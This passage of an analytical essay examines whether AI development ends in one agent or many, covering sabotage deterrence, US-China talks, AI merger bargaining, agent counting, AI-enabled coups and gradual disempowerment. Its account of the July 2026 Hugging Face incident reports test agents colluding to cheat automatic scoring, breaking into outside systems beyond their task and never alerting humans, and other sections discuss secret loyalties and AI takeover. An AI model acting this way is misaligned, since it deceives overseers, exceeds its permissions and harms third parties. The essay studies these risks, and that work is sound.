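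The police would have to be stronger than any rogue member. Suppose one of ten equally capable AIs starts doubling its capability every month while the others stand still. It would overtake the other nine combined in a little over three months, so they would have to notice and act before then. This assumes that nine AIs working together are nine times as capable as one, which is generous if they distrust one another. A rogue might not need to overtake them if it could release a deadly virus, though Turchin and colleagues think enough mutual surveillance could probably prevent such an attack.

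They expect a slower takeoff to produce more superintelligences, and the number of superintelligences to affect how those systems behave. Two might end up in something like the Cold War, while several dozen might resemble today's states. These comparisons are the only evidence that such a network could last, and they are mixed. States have coexisted for centuries, but they have also fought many wars, and no state can double its strength in a month, as a superintelligence might.

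### Tools instead of agents

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed that superintelligence need not be an agent. Turchin and colleagues describe his "Comprehensive AI Services" as many narrow tools, each superhuman at one kind of work and none with goals of its own. They give the primitive example of Google, whose search engine, email and file storage work together without forming an agent.

In such a world people would still choose what to do, so the agents able to cause a catastrophe would be the people with access to the tools. Turchin's sequence would stop before its last stage, possibly with millions of such people. Turchin and colleagues hope the services could also provide enough surveillance to find rogue AIs.

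The writer Gwern Branwen objected that tools tend to become agents because agents are more efficient. A company that must approve every step its software takes will be slower than a competitor that lets the software act. Developments since 2019 support him. Developers now sell AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and the models that broke into AISI's simulated networks received only an objective. AI services may remain common, but competition has not kept AI limited to services.

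### Deterrence by sabotage

States might stop one another from getting a superintelligence first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate the world through AI. The name echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack.

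A formal model shows why the nuclear version might not work for AI. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear state strikes first only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, I is the cost of attacking, and D is the damage from retaliation. If π is 0.5 and I is 10, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 120 when D is 100, or 1,020 when D is 1,000. More destructive weapons therefore make a first strike less attractive. In the model's AI race, even an enormous D gives a state no reason to wait, because its rival may go ahead anyway and holding back does nothing to prevent a disaster. Sabotage would change this by giving the state that waits a way to stop its rival.

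In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think sabotage is practical because data centres cost billions of dollars and produce so much heat that they are hard to put underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. States would begin with warnings and minor disruption and save physical attacks for last.

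Critics have found several weaknesses:

- Rivals may be unable to see what they are supposed to stop. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that the scheme depends on mutual observation. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues note, and tests of its capability are imprecise.
- There may be too little time. David Abecassis argues that recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years.
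- The threat may not deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, observe that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. It may as well try.
- Projects may become too well protected. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only missile strikes would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

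In reply to the third objection, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by doing so. That is a good reason to think threats would slow a race, but a weaker reason to think they would stop it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that the whole scheme assumes states can detect some stage of progress at which an attack would still prevent superintelligence, but nobody has shown where that stage is.

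States have sabotaged weapons programmes before. Turchin and colleagues mention Stuxnet, the computer virus that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, but no comparable attack on a leading AI project is publicly known. If MAIM worked, it would preserve several powerful states by ensuring that none had a superintelligence. It would therefore postpone the question of whether several superintelligences could coexist. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to last only for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify.

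*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes relying on resilience instead of sabotage. A country that could absorb an attack and rebuild would have less to fear from a rival's head start, and so less reason to strike first. Resilience would also make a decisive attack take longer, which favours the follower in the Lag-Attack-Defence model. It would do little against a leader whose advantage kept growing while the follower rebuilt.

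### Agreements to slow down

Rivals could also agree to limits, and calls for this grew in 2026. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, a co-author of the MAIM proposal and now Meta's chief AI officer, warned against a "handover" of society to AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari then called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

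Governments and companies have agreed to much less. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police".

That same month the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the American statement calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese one the "AI Dialogue". The American name can mislead because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. In November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

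Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump has also rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

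As of December 2026, the two countries are talking, but neither the accord nor the dialogue limits how capable an AI system may become. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a limit might still be in each country's interest. The main obstacle is verification. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt without a reliable way to catch cheating. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might help countries monitor agreements and make binding commitments. A slowdown that both countries kept to would help followers stay close to the leader, so several superintelligences would be more likely than one if the limits later ended.

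### Merging by agreement

Even a stable group of superintelligences might choose to merge into one. In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008), a computer engineer, compared AIs with companies that want to cooperate. Two companies can trade, which involves haggling, enforcing contracts and missing some opportunities because each hides information. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these problems but creates agency costs, the losses from managers and employees putting their own interests before the company's.

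Two AIs could avoid the agency costs by building a third whose only goal was a weighted average of their own goals, and then giving it everything they owned. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

An example with invented numbers shows the attraction. Two superintelligences, one stronger than the other, compete for 100 units of resources. Each wants resources only for its own goal. Each extra unit is worth less to it than the last, with the total value equal to the square root of the number of units, so 25 units are worth 5 and 100 are worth 10. A war would destroy 36 units and give the winner the other 64, which are worth 8. If the stronger system has a 75 per cent chance of winning, war is worth 6 to it on average and 2 to the weaker one.

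Alternatively, they could build a successor that maximises

(a × value to the stronger) + (b × value to the weaker)

where a and b are the weights they agree on. The successor would divide the resources in the ratio a² to b².

| Choice | Units for each goal (stronger, weaker) | Value to the stronger | Value to the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 64 and 0, or 0 and 64 | 6.0 on average | 2.0 on average |
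| Successor with equal weights | 50 and 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Successor with weights of 2 to 1 | 80 and 20 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| Successor with weights of 3 to 1 | 90 and 10 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| Successor with weights of 6 to 1 | 97 and 3 | 9.9 | 1.6 |

Both systems prefer any of the first three successors to war, but the weaker system would rather fight than accept a successor with weights of 6 to 1. The stronger should accept anything above 36 units and the weaker anything above 4, so they have a wide range to bargain over.

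Now suppose they settle on 2 to 1, but neither can inspect the successor. The stronger system could secretly build one that ignored its partner's goal, which would raise its own value from 8.9 to 10. The weaker system would give up all its resources and get nothing in return. It should agree only if it thinks the successor is at least 45 per cent likely to honour the deal, since otherwise war is worth more to it. If the weaker system could tamper with the design, the stronger would need to be 67 per cent confident. Neither has grounds for that confidence, because each knows the other would gain by cheating and would not be caught. They therefore fight, although both would have preferred the deal. Inspection solves this problem by letting either system detect cheating and withdraw before it gives anything up.

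A deal can also fail if both systems are certain of winning a war, because each would then demand at least 64 of the 100 units. Rendall and colleagues fear that states could make the same kind of mistake, since AI could make the balance of power so hard to judge that both sides expect to win. The form of the goals can also prevent a deal. If each extra unit were worth as much as the one before, a successor that weighted the goals 2 to 1 would spend everything on the stronger system's goal, and the weaker system would never agree to that.

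Dai noticed a further limit for minds that can rewrite themselves but cannot merge. They could all adopt a common goal if a trusted third party checked that everyone had done so. Groups could combine this way until only two were left, with no third party to check them, so Turchin's sequence would end with two agents instead of one.

Bargaining of this kind assumes that a system's goals can be identified and checked. Developers cannot reliably identify the goals of today's models, which are neural networks with billions of parameters. No AI systems are known to have merged by bargaining. Engineers sometimes combine models by averaging their parameters, but the engineers choose the mixture. An AI that obeyed its owner would need permission to merge, so a merger of obedient AIs would be an agreement between the companies or governments that own them.

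Even a successful merger would remove only the rival AIs, and would leave people with dangerous pathogens as capable as before.

### Growth without supervision

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, described a second route to a single AI that does not require AIs to have goals anyone can read. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Large companies have advantages such as spreading fixed costs over more sales, but they become harder to coordinate as they grow. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might misunderstand or work against each other, and 1,000 form almost 500,000. At some size the extra coordination costs cancel the advantages, and the company stops growing.

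Dai argued that copies of one AGI, all loyal to the same chief executive, would remove most of these costs because they would have no careers to protect and no reason to hide mistakes from one another. A company run by such copies could keep growing, and Dai saw no efficiency reason why they should not run an entire economy. A country might nationalise its industries, put them under one AGI and outcompete countries that refused to do the same.

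This argument is strongest within a single country. If several countries did the same, each would have its own AGI, and none would necessarily absorb the rest. The number of top-level powers would fall to one only if one country had another advantage, such as much better AI or far more computers. Dai also assumed that conflicting interests cause nearly all the difficulty of coordinating, but copies with identical goals would still have to share what each had learned.

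Companies already run many copies of the same model, so this mechanism is closer to existing practice than merger by bargaining. But people still check the work, and the leading AI developers keep overtaking one another. Dai's argument would have stronger support if companies that replaced most of their staff with AI grew far beyond the usual size in their industries.

### Shared values and shared rules

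The two remaining mechanisms come from Bostrom's paper on singletons. The first is convergence on the same values. He counts the shared values and everyone who holds them as a single "agency" in a broad sense, so no agent would have to conquer or absorb another.

Convergence on the same values would lead to unity only if those values concerned the state of the world and not who was in charge of it. Two AIs that both want to cure disease can work together, but two that each want to control the world would fight over it. Turchin and colleagues mention that evolving AIs might come to hold values like those of humans, because evolution formed human values too. That is a weak reason to expect unity, since evolution also produced animals very different from humans, such as wasps, and humans still go to war with each other despite sharing much the same evolved nature.

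Bostrom's other mechanism, a moral code whose followers favour one another, works only if enough agents adopt it and can detect anyone who breaks it. Suppose an agent loses 10 units a year by following the code and gains 1 unit a year from each other follower's favours. An agent then gains by joining only if more than ten others have joined, so the code would die out with fewer followers and spread to everybody with more. If followers could not identify pretenders, who would receive the favours without following the code, the code would collapse.

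A code like this would form a singleton only if it was detailed enough to direct the whole world towards common goals. An agreement not to attack one another would keep the peace but leave many independent powers. Trade agreements and military alliances already reward members in a similar way, yet none has spread to every state and directed them all. There is even less evidence from AI systems. Models from different companies often give similar answers to moral questions, but this may be because they learn from much of the same text and their developers train them to behave in similar ways.

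### Signs of a merger or a lasting balance

Experiments could test the bargaining argument before anyone builds a superintelligence. Researchers could give two AI agents conflicting goals and unequal resources in a simulated economy, and let them fight, trade or merge by building a joint successor. The agents would be able to inspect the successor's code in only some trials. If they usually merged when they could inspect it and fought when they could not, that would support Dai's account. If they preferred to trade even when they could inspect the code, voluntary merger would look less likely.

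To test whether AIs' values converge, researchers would need AIs trained on different material by developers with different aims. If the values of these AIs grew more alike as they became more capable, that would be much better evidence of convergence than agreement among today's models.

A written agreement between the United States and China that capped AI training and allowed inspectors into data centres would show that rival states can limit development together. If a state accepted limits after being sabotaged, deterrence would look workable, but if it moved its computers into bunkers and carried on, Rehman's objection would have been right.

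## What counts as one agent?

Counting AIs is difficult even if none of them merge. A person has one body, but a trained model can run as thousands of copies on computers in several countries, each doing a different job. Any copy may start others or stop running when its job ends. Turchin's claim that one agent remains has no clear meaning until someone defines what counts as one agent.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes two ways to count digital minds. Analysts could count each piece of hardware as one mind, but the same hardware may run several models. They could count computations instead, which avoids the question of identity, but the total would not show whether the computations served one plan or many.

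When AIs do harm, courts will need to know what counts as one agent. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of these systems used a defence contractor's network without permission. Nobody can say which system did it, or how many actors were involved.

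Arbel and colleagues say the law needs both "thin" identity, which ties each AI's actions to a responsible person, and "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals so that a penalty affects the agent that did the harm. They illustrate thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for whatever Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both are content as long as either gets her way, punishing only one leaves the other free to act for both, so the law has to treat them as a single agent with two bodies.

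### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they behaved. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, so they worked together on ways to cheat the automatic scoring. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

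Some of the other 500 may have stopped running before the attack or had little chance to join, so we can't conclude that they all refused. METR looked at 533 agents that were active at the time and had been in contact with the group for at least four hours beforehand. Over 90 per cent of them joined. One agent stayed out because it judged the activity malicious. Many others noted that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. None tried to alert a human, and only a handful considered it.

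In some ways the agents behaved like separate individuals. They used names, answered each other's questions and complained when someone overwrote their work. After one agent posted under another's name by mistake, several began to sign their messages cryptographically. One agent asked the group whether it should email a researcher to request data. Another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent accepted this.

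In other ways the agents behaved like parts of one organisation. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and more computing time left, which then directed much of the group's work. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own results, so that others could learn. One concluded "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice", though it was reluctant to throw away its remaining time.

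### Four tests

The simplest test counts every copy with the same trained parameters as one agent. By this test, the attack involved about two agents, since METR attributes roughly 95 per cent of the attackers to an internal research model and 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol. But copies of a model can make different choices when they have different tasks and information. The test would also count copies of an open-weight model run by two enemy states as a single agent, which is absurd.

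A second test counts agents by their goals, as thick identity does. By this test, the July attack could have involved anywhere from one agent to about 700. Each agent was trying to pass its own task, which suggests hundreds of separate agents with similar aims. But some were willing to fail for the good of the group, which suggests a common goal. METR used AI to classify why 100 agents joined at the busiest time. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scoring or access to it, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Most of them may therefore have cooperated because it served their own separate goals.

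Under the third test, common control, agents count as one if a single party can stop them all. The attackers pass this test because OpenAI ran the computers they depended on and could have shut them all down. But the power to stop agents is useful only to someone who knows they need stopping. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Hugging Face cut off the remaining attackers on 13 July. The test correctly identifies OpenAI as able to end the attack, although nobody there had chosen to start it.

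The last test is whether the agents fail together. If 1,200 agents all overlook the same danger, they offer little more protection than one. Their failure to alert anyone suggests that they do fail together. METR faced a similar problem in its investigation. The transcripts were so long that it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and a model reviewing the work of its own copies is not an independent check. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators noticed no lies, but they could not rule out that it had misled them.

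| Test | Number of agents in the July attack | A case where the test misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained parameters | About two | Enemy states run copies of one open-weight model |
| Same goals | From one to about 700 | Strangers seek the same cure but never work together |
| Common control | One, if OpenAI had noticed in time | A government can arrest any of its citizens, who still make their own plans |
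| Failures that occur together | Unknown | Rival companies' AIs all stop when a shared data centre loses power |

The right test for whether systems count as one agent depends on which of Turchin's numbers we want. Common control is a good test for the number of top-level powers, because that number depends on who can stop whom. The number of capable actors depends on whether agents choose independently, so their goals and shared failures matter more there. Identical parameters are evidence that systems should count as one agent, but they don't settle either count.

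On this view, Turchin's last stage could contain millions of copies of a superintelligence and still have one top-level power, provided the system as a whole could stop any copy that turned against it. If it could not, the single agent might split into several. The count also depends on how large a region it covers. Bostrom notes that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another, while a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

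Arbel and colleagues expect the law could make AIs sort themselves into units that are easier to count. They propose the "A-corp", a company that people own but AIs run. It would own money and computing power, so the AIs in charge would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and disappear. This mechanism might produce agents with clear boundaries, but it wouldn't reduce them to one.

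### An effective number of agents

Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview relatives, who tend to give similar answers. Ten members of one family reveal less about a country than ten strangers do, so statisticians use a formula to convert the number of relatives into the number of unrelated people who would be equally informative. Applying this formula to AI agents is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its inputs for the July attack.

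Suppose each agent scores 1 if it joins an attack and 0 if it doesn't. If the agents are independent, their individual differences tend to cancel out, and the variance of the group's average score is v/n, where v is the variance of one agent's score and n is the number of agents. If the scores have an average correlation of r, less cancels out and the variance is v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n. A group of independent agents would vary by the same amount if its size were

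effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Average correlation (r) | 700 agents | 1,200 agents | 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 1,200 | 1 million |
| 0.001 | 412 | 546 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 88 | 92 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unless the correlation (r) is very small, it hardly matters whether the July incident involved 700 agents or 1,200. If r is 0.5, either group is equivalent to about two independent agents. Adding copies can never raise the effective number above 1/r, so even a million agents count as no more than 100 if r is 0.01. Sotos's formula assumes that actors are independent, so it would greatly overstate how many separate chances of catastrophe a million copies create.

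A group with a low effective number can still be powerful, because 1,200 agents that decide as one can do 1,200 jobs at once. METR believes the group reached several results that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. The formula also describes averages, so it can miss a single important dissenter, such as an agent that warns a human.

We can't infer the correlation from the high rate of participation, because the attack happened only once. Ninety per cent might join because each agent independently has a 90 per cent chance of joining, or because something persuades nearly all of them together. Repeating the test would help show which explanation is right. If the 533 agents were independent, the share that joined would typically vary by about 1.3 percentage points between runs, compared with about 21 points if the correlation were 0.5.

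Communication between the agents probably raised the correlation. Participation rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent showed that a way into Hugging Face worked. METR also cites a researcher who suggested that training to collaborate in some situations may have made the agents treat each other's messages as instructions. Copies that could not communicate might have behaved much more independently.

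Models can also make the same mistakes without communicating. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random guessing would produce agreement a third of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Answering test questions is very different from joining an attack, but the finding is a reason to doubt that AIs from ten developers would provide ten independent safeguards.

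### The AI or the people who command it?

If an AI is obedient, the agent may be the person who gives it orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. Past coups needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. If AI systems did that work, coup leaders would need far fewer people.

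They describe three dangers. Leaders could build AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law or an institution. Someone could plant a secret loyalty in systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Replacing people with copies of one AI is dangerous partly because the copies' choices are correlated, which removes the protection of many separate consciences. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 soldiers, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that all of them stay silent is about one in 23,000. If 1,000 copies of one AI replace them and all make the same choice, with a 1 per cent chance that they expose the plot, the chance that it stays secret is 99 per cent. The same correlation would help defenders if developers successfully trained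 the AI to refuse to take part in coups, because every copy would refuse.

Secret loyalties make common control hard to judge. A government might believe it could shut down its military AI, and the AI might obey every order until its real master gave a conflicting one. Anyone counting top-level powers from an organisation chart would then get the wrong number. Inspectors would have to find out whom the system obeys when orders conflict.

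The simplest way to count an AI that always obeys one person is to treat the two as a single agent with the person's goals. Turchin's sequence might then end with a human dictator and a very powerful tool instead of a "SuperAI". Under Torres's distinction between tools and agents, the AI would be a tool. A dictator might die, change their mind or quarrel with an heir, whereas an AI with fixed goals could outlast any dictator or heir. The July agents fit neither description neatly. OpenAI gave them their tasks and ran their computers, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of those tasks.

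A successful coup would reduce the number of powerful people inside one country, but it would leave a single power in the world only if the new rulers could also defeat or absorb every other state. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several institutions access to the most capable AI, auditing models for secret loyalties, and making rules against helping with coups, with no exception for heads of government. If these measures worked, a seizure of power would again need the cooperation of many people.

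### Catastrophes that no agent chooses

All of these tests assume that some agent causes the catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes risks posed by a single agent from those that arise when several interact and nobody can trace the harm to one of them. In a tightly connected supply chain, for example, a small disruption might set off a series of failures that stops the whole system, even though each part works as its designers intended.

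*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the risks of such interactions into miscoordination, where agents with compatible goals fail to cooperate; conflict, where their goals clash; and collusion, where they cooperate against the wishes of others. The July incident was mainly collusion, with some miscoordination when agents overwrote one another's work. Testing each agent in isolation might not have revealed either problem.

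In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption. Each harm weakens society's ability to cope with the others, until a shock that a healthy society would survive causes an irreversible collapse. Each harm may come from a different agent, none of which could cause a catastrophe alone.

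*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without any dramatic event. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI does the work, a company gains by replacing its staff, and a state can fund itself by taxing AI companies instead of wages. Elections and consumer choice may survive, but people lose the bargaining power that made leaders pay attention to them. Changes in one area also speed up changes in others. For example, companies with more money can lobby for laws that help them replace more people.

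In such a case, the number of actors able to cause a catastrophe could be zero until the end. No company could deliberately disempower humanity, and a company that held back might lose business to its competitors. Turchin's advice to reduce the number of agents and improve their morals would not address the cause, the incentives all the companies face. His count would omit this danger, as it omits Critch and Tsimerman's unintended catastrophes.

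The best reply on Turchin's behalf is that a single power might end the drift. Competing companies and states may be unable to stop replacing people, because any that stopped would fall behind. A singleton could solve this, like other coordination problems, by imposing one rule on all of them. Drift could even help create a singleton, if a society in crisis handed power to whoever promised order.

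This reply shows that counting top-level powers is still useful, but it does not justify counting capable actors. A singleton could stop the drift but might not want to. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about states would also apply to a world government, which would have little need of its citizens if it got its income and soldiers from AI. Moving from many powers to one might therefore make the loss of human influence permanent.

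### Experiments with copies

Researchers could measure how independently copies of an AI agent act by giving the same group the same temptation to cheat many times in a sealed simulation, and letting them communicate in half the runs. If the share that cheated varied widely from run to run even without communication, the copies would have a common weakness. If it varied widely only when they could communicate, cutting off contact would be an effective safeguard.

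Another experiment could give copies of one model to two owners with opposing interests and test whether any copies secretly helped each other at their owners' expense. If the copies served their owners faithfully, it would make sense to count those under the same control as one agent. If they colluded, several governments that relied on the same model might all depend on one agent without knowing it. The number of top-level powers could then fall to one without a war, a treaty or a merger.

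Kulveit and colleagues' account of drift would gain support if economic and political records showed that wages supplied a shrinking share of government income and public opinion had less and less effect on policy, even though no person or AI had seized power. If people kept their influence over governments even after AI did most of the work, counting the agents able to cause a catastrophe would be a better guide to the danger.
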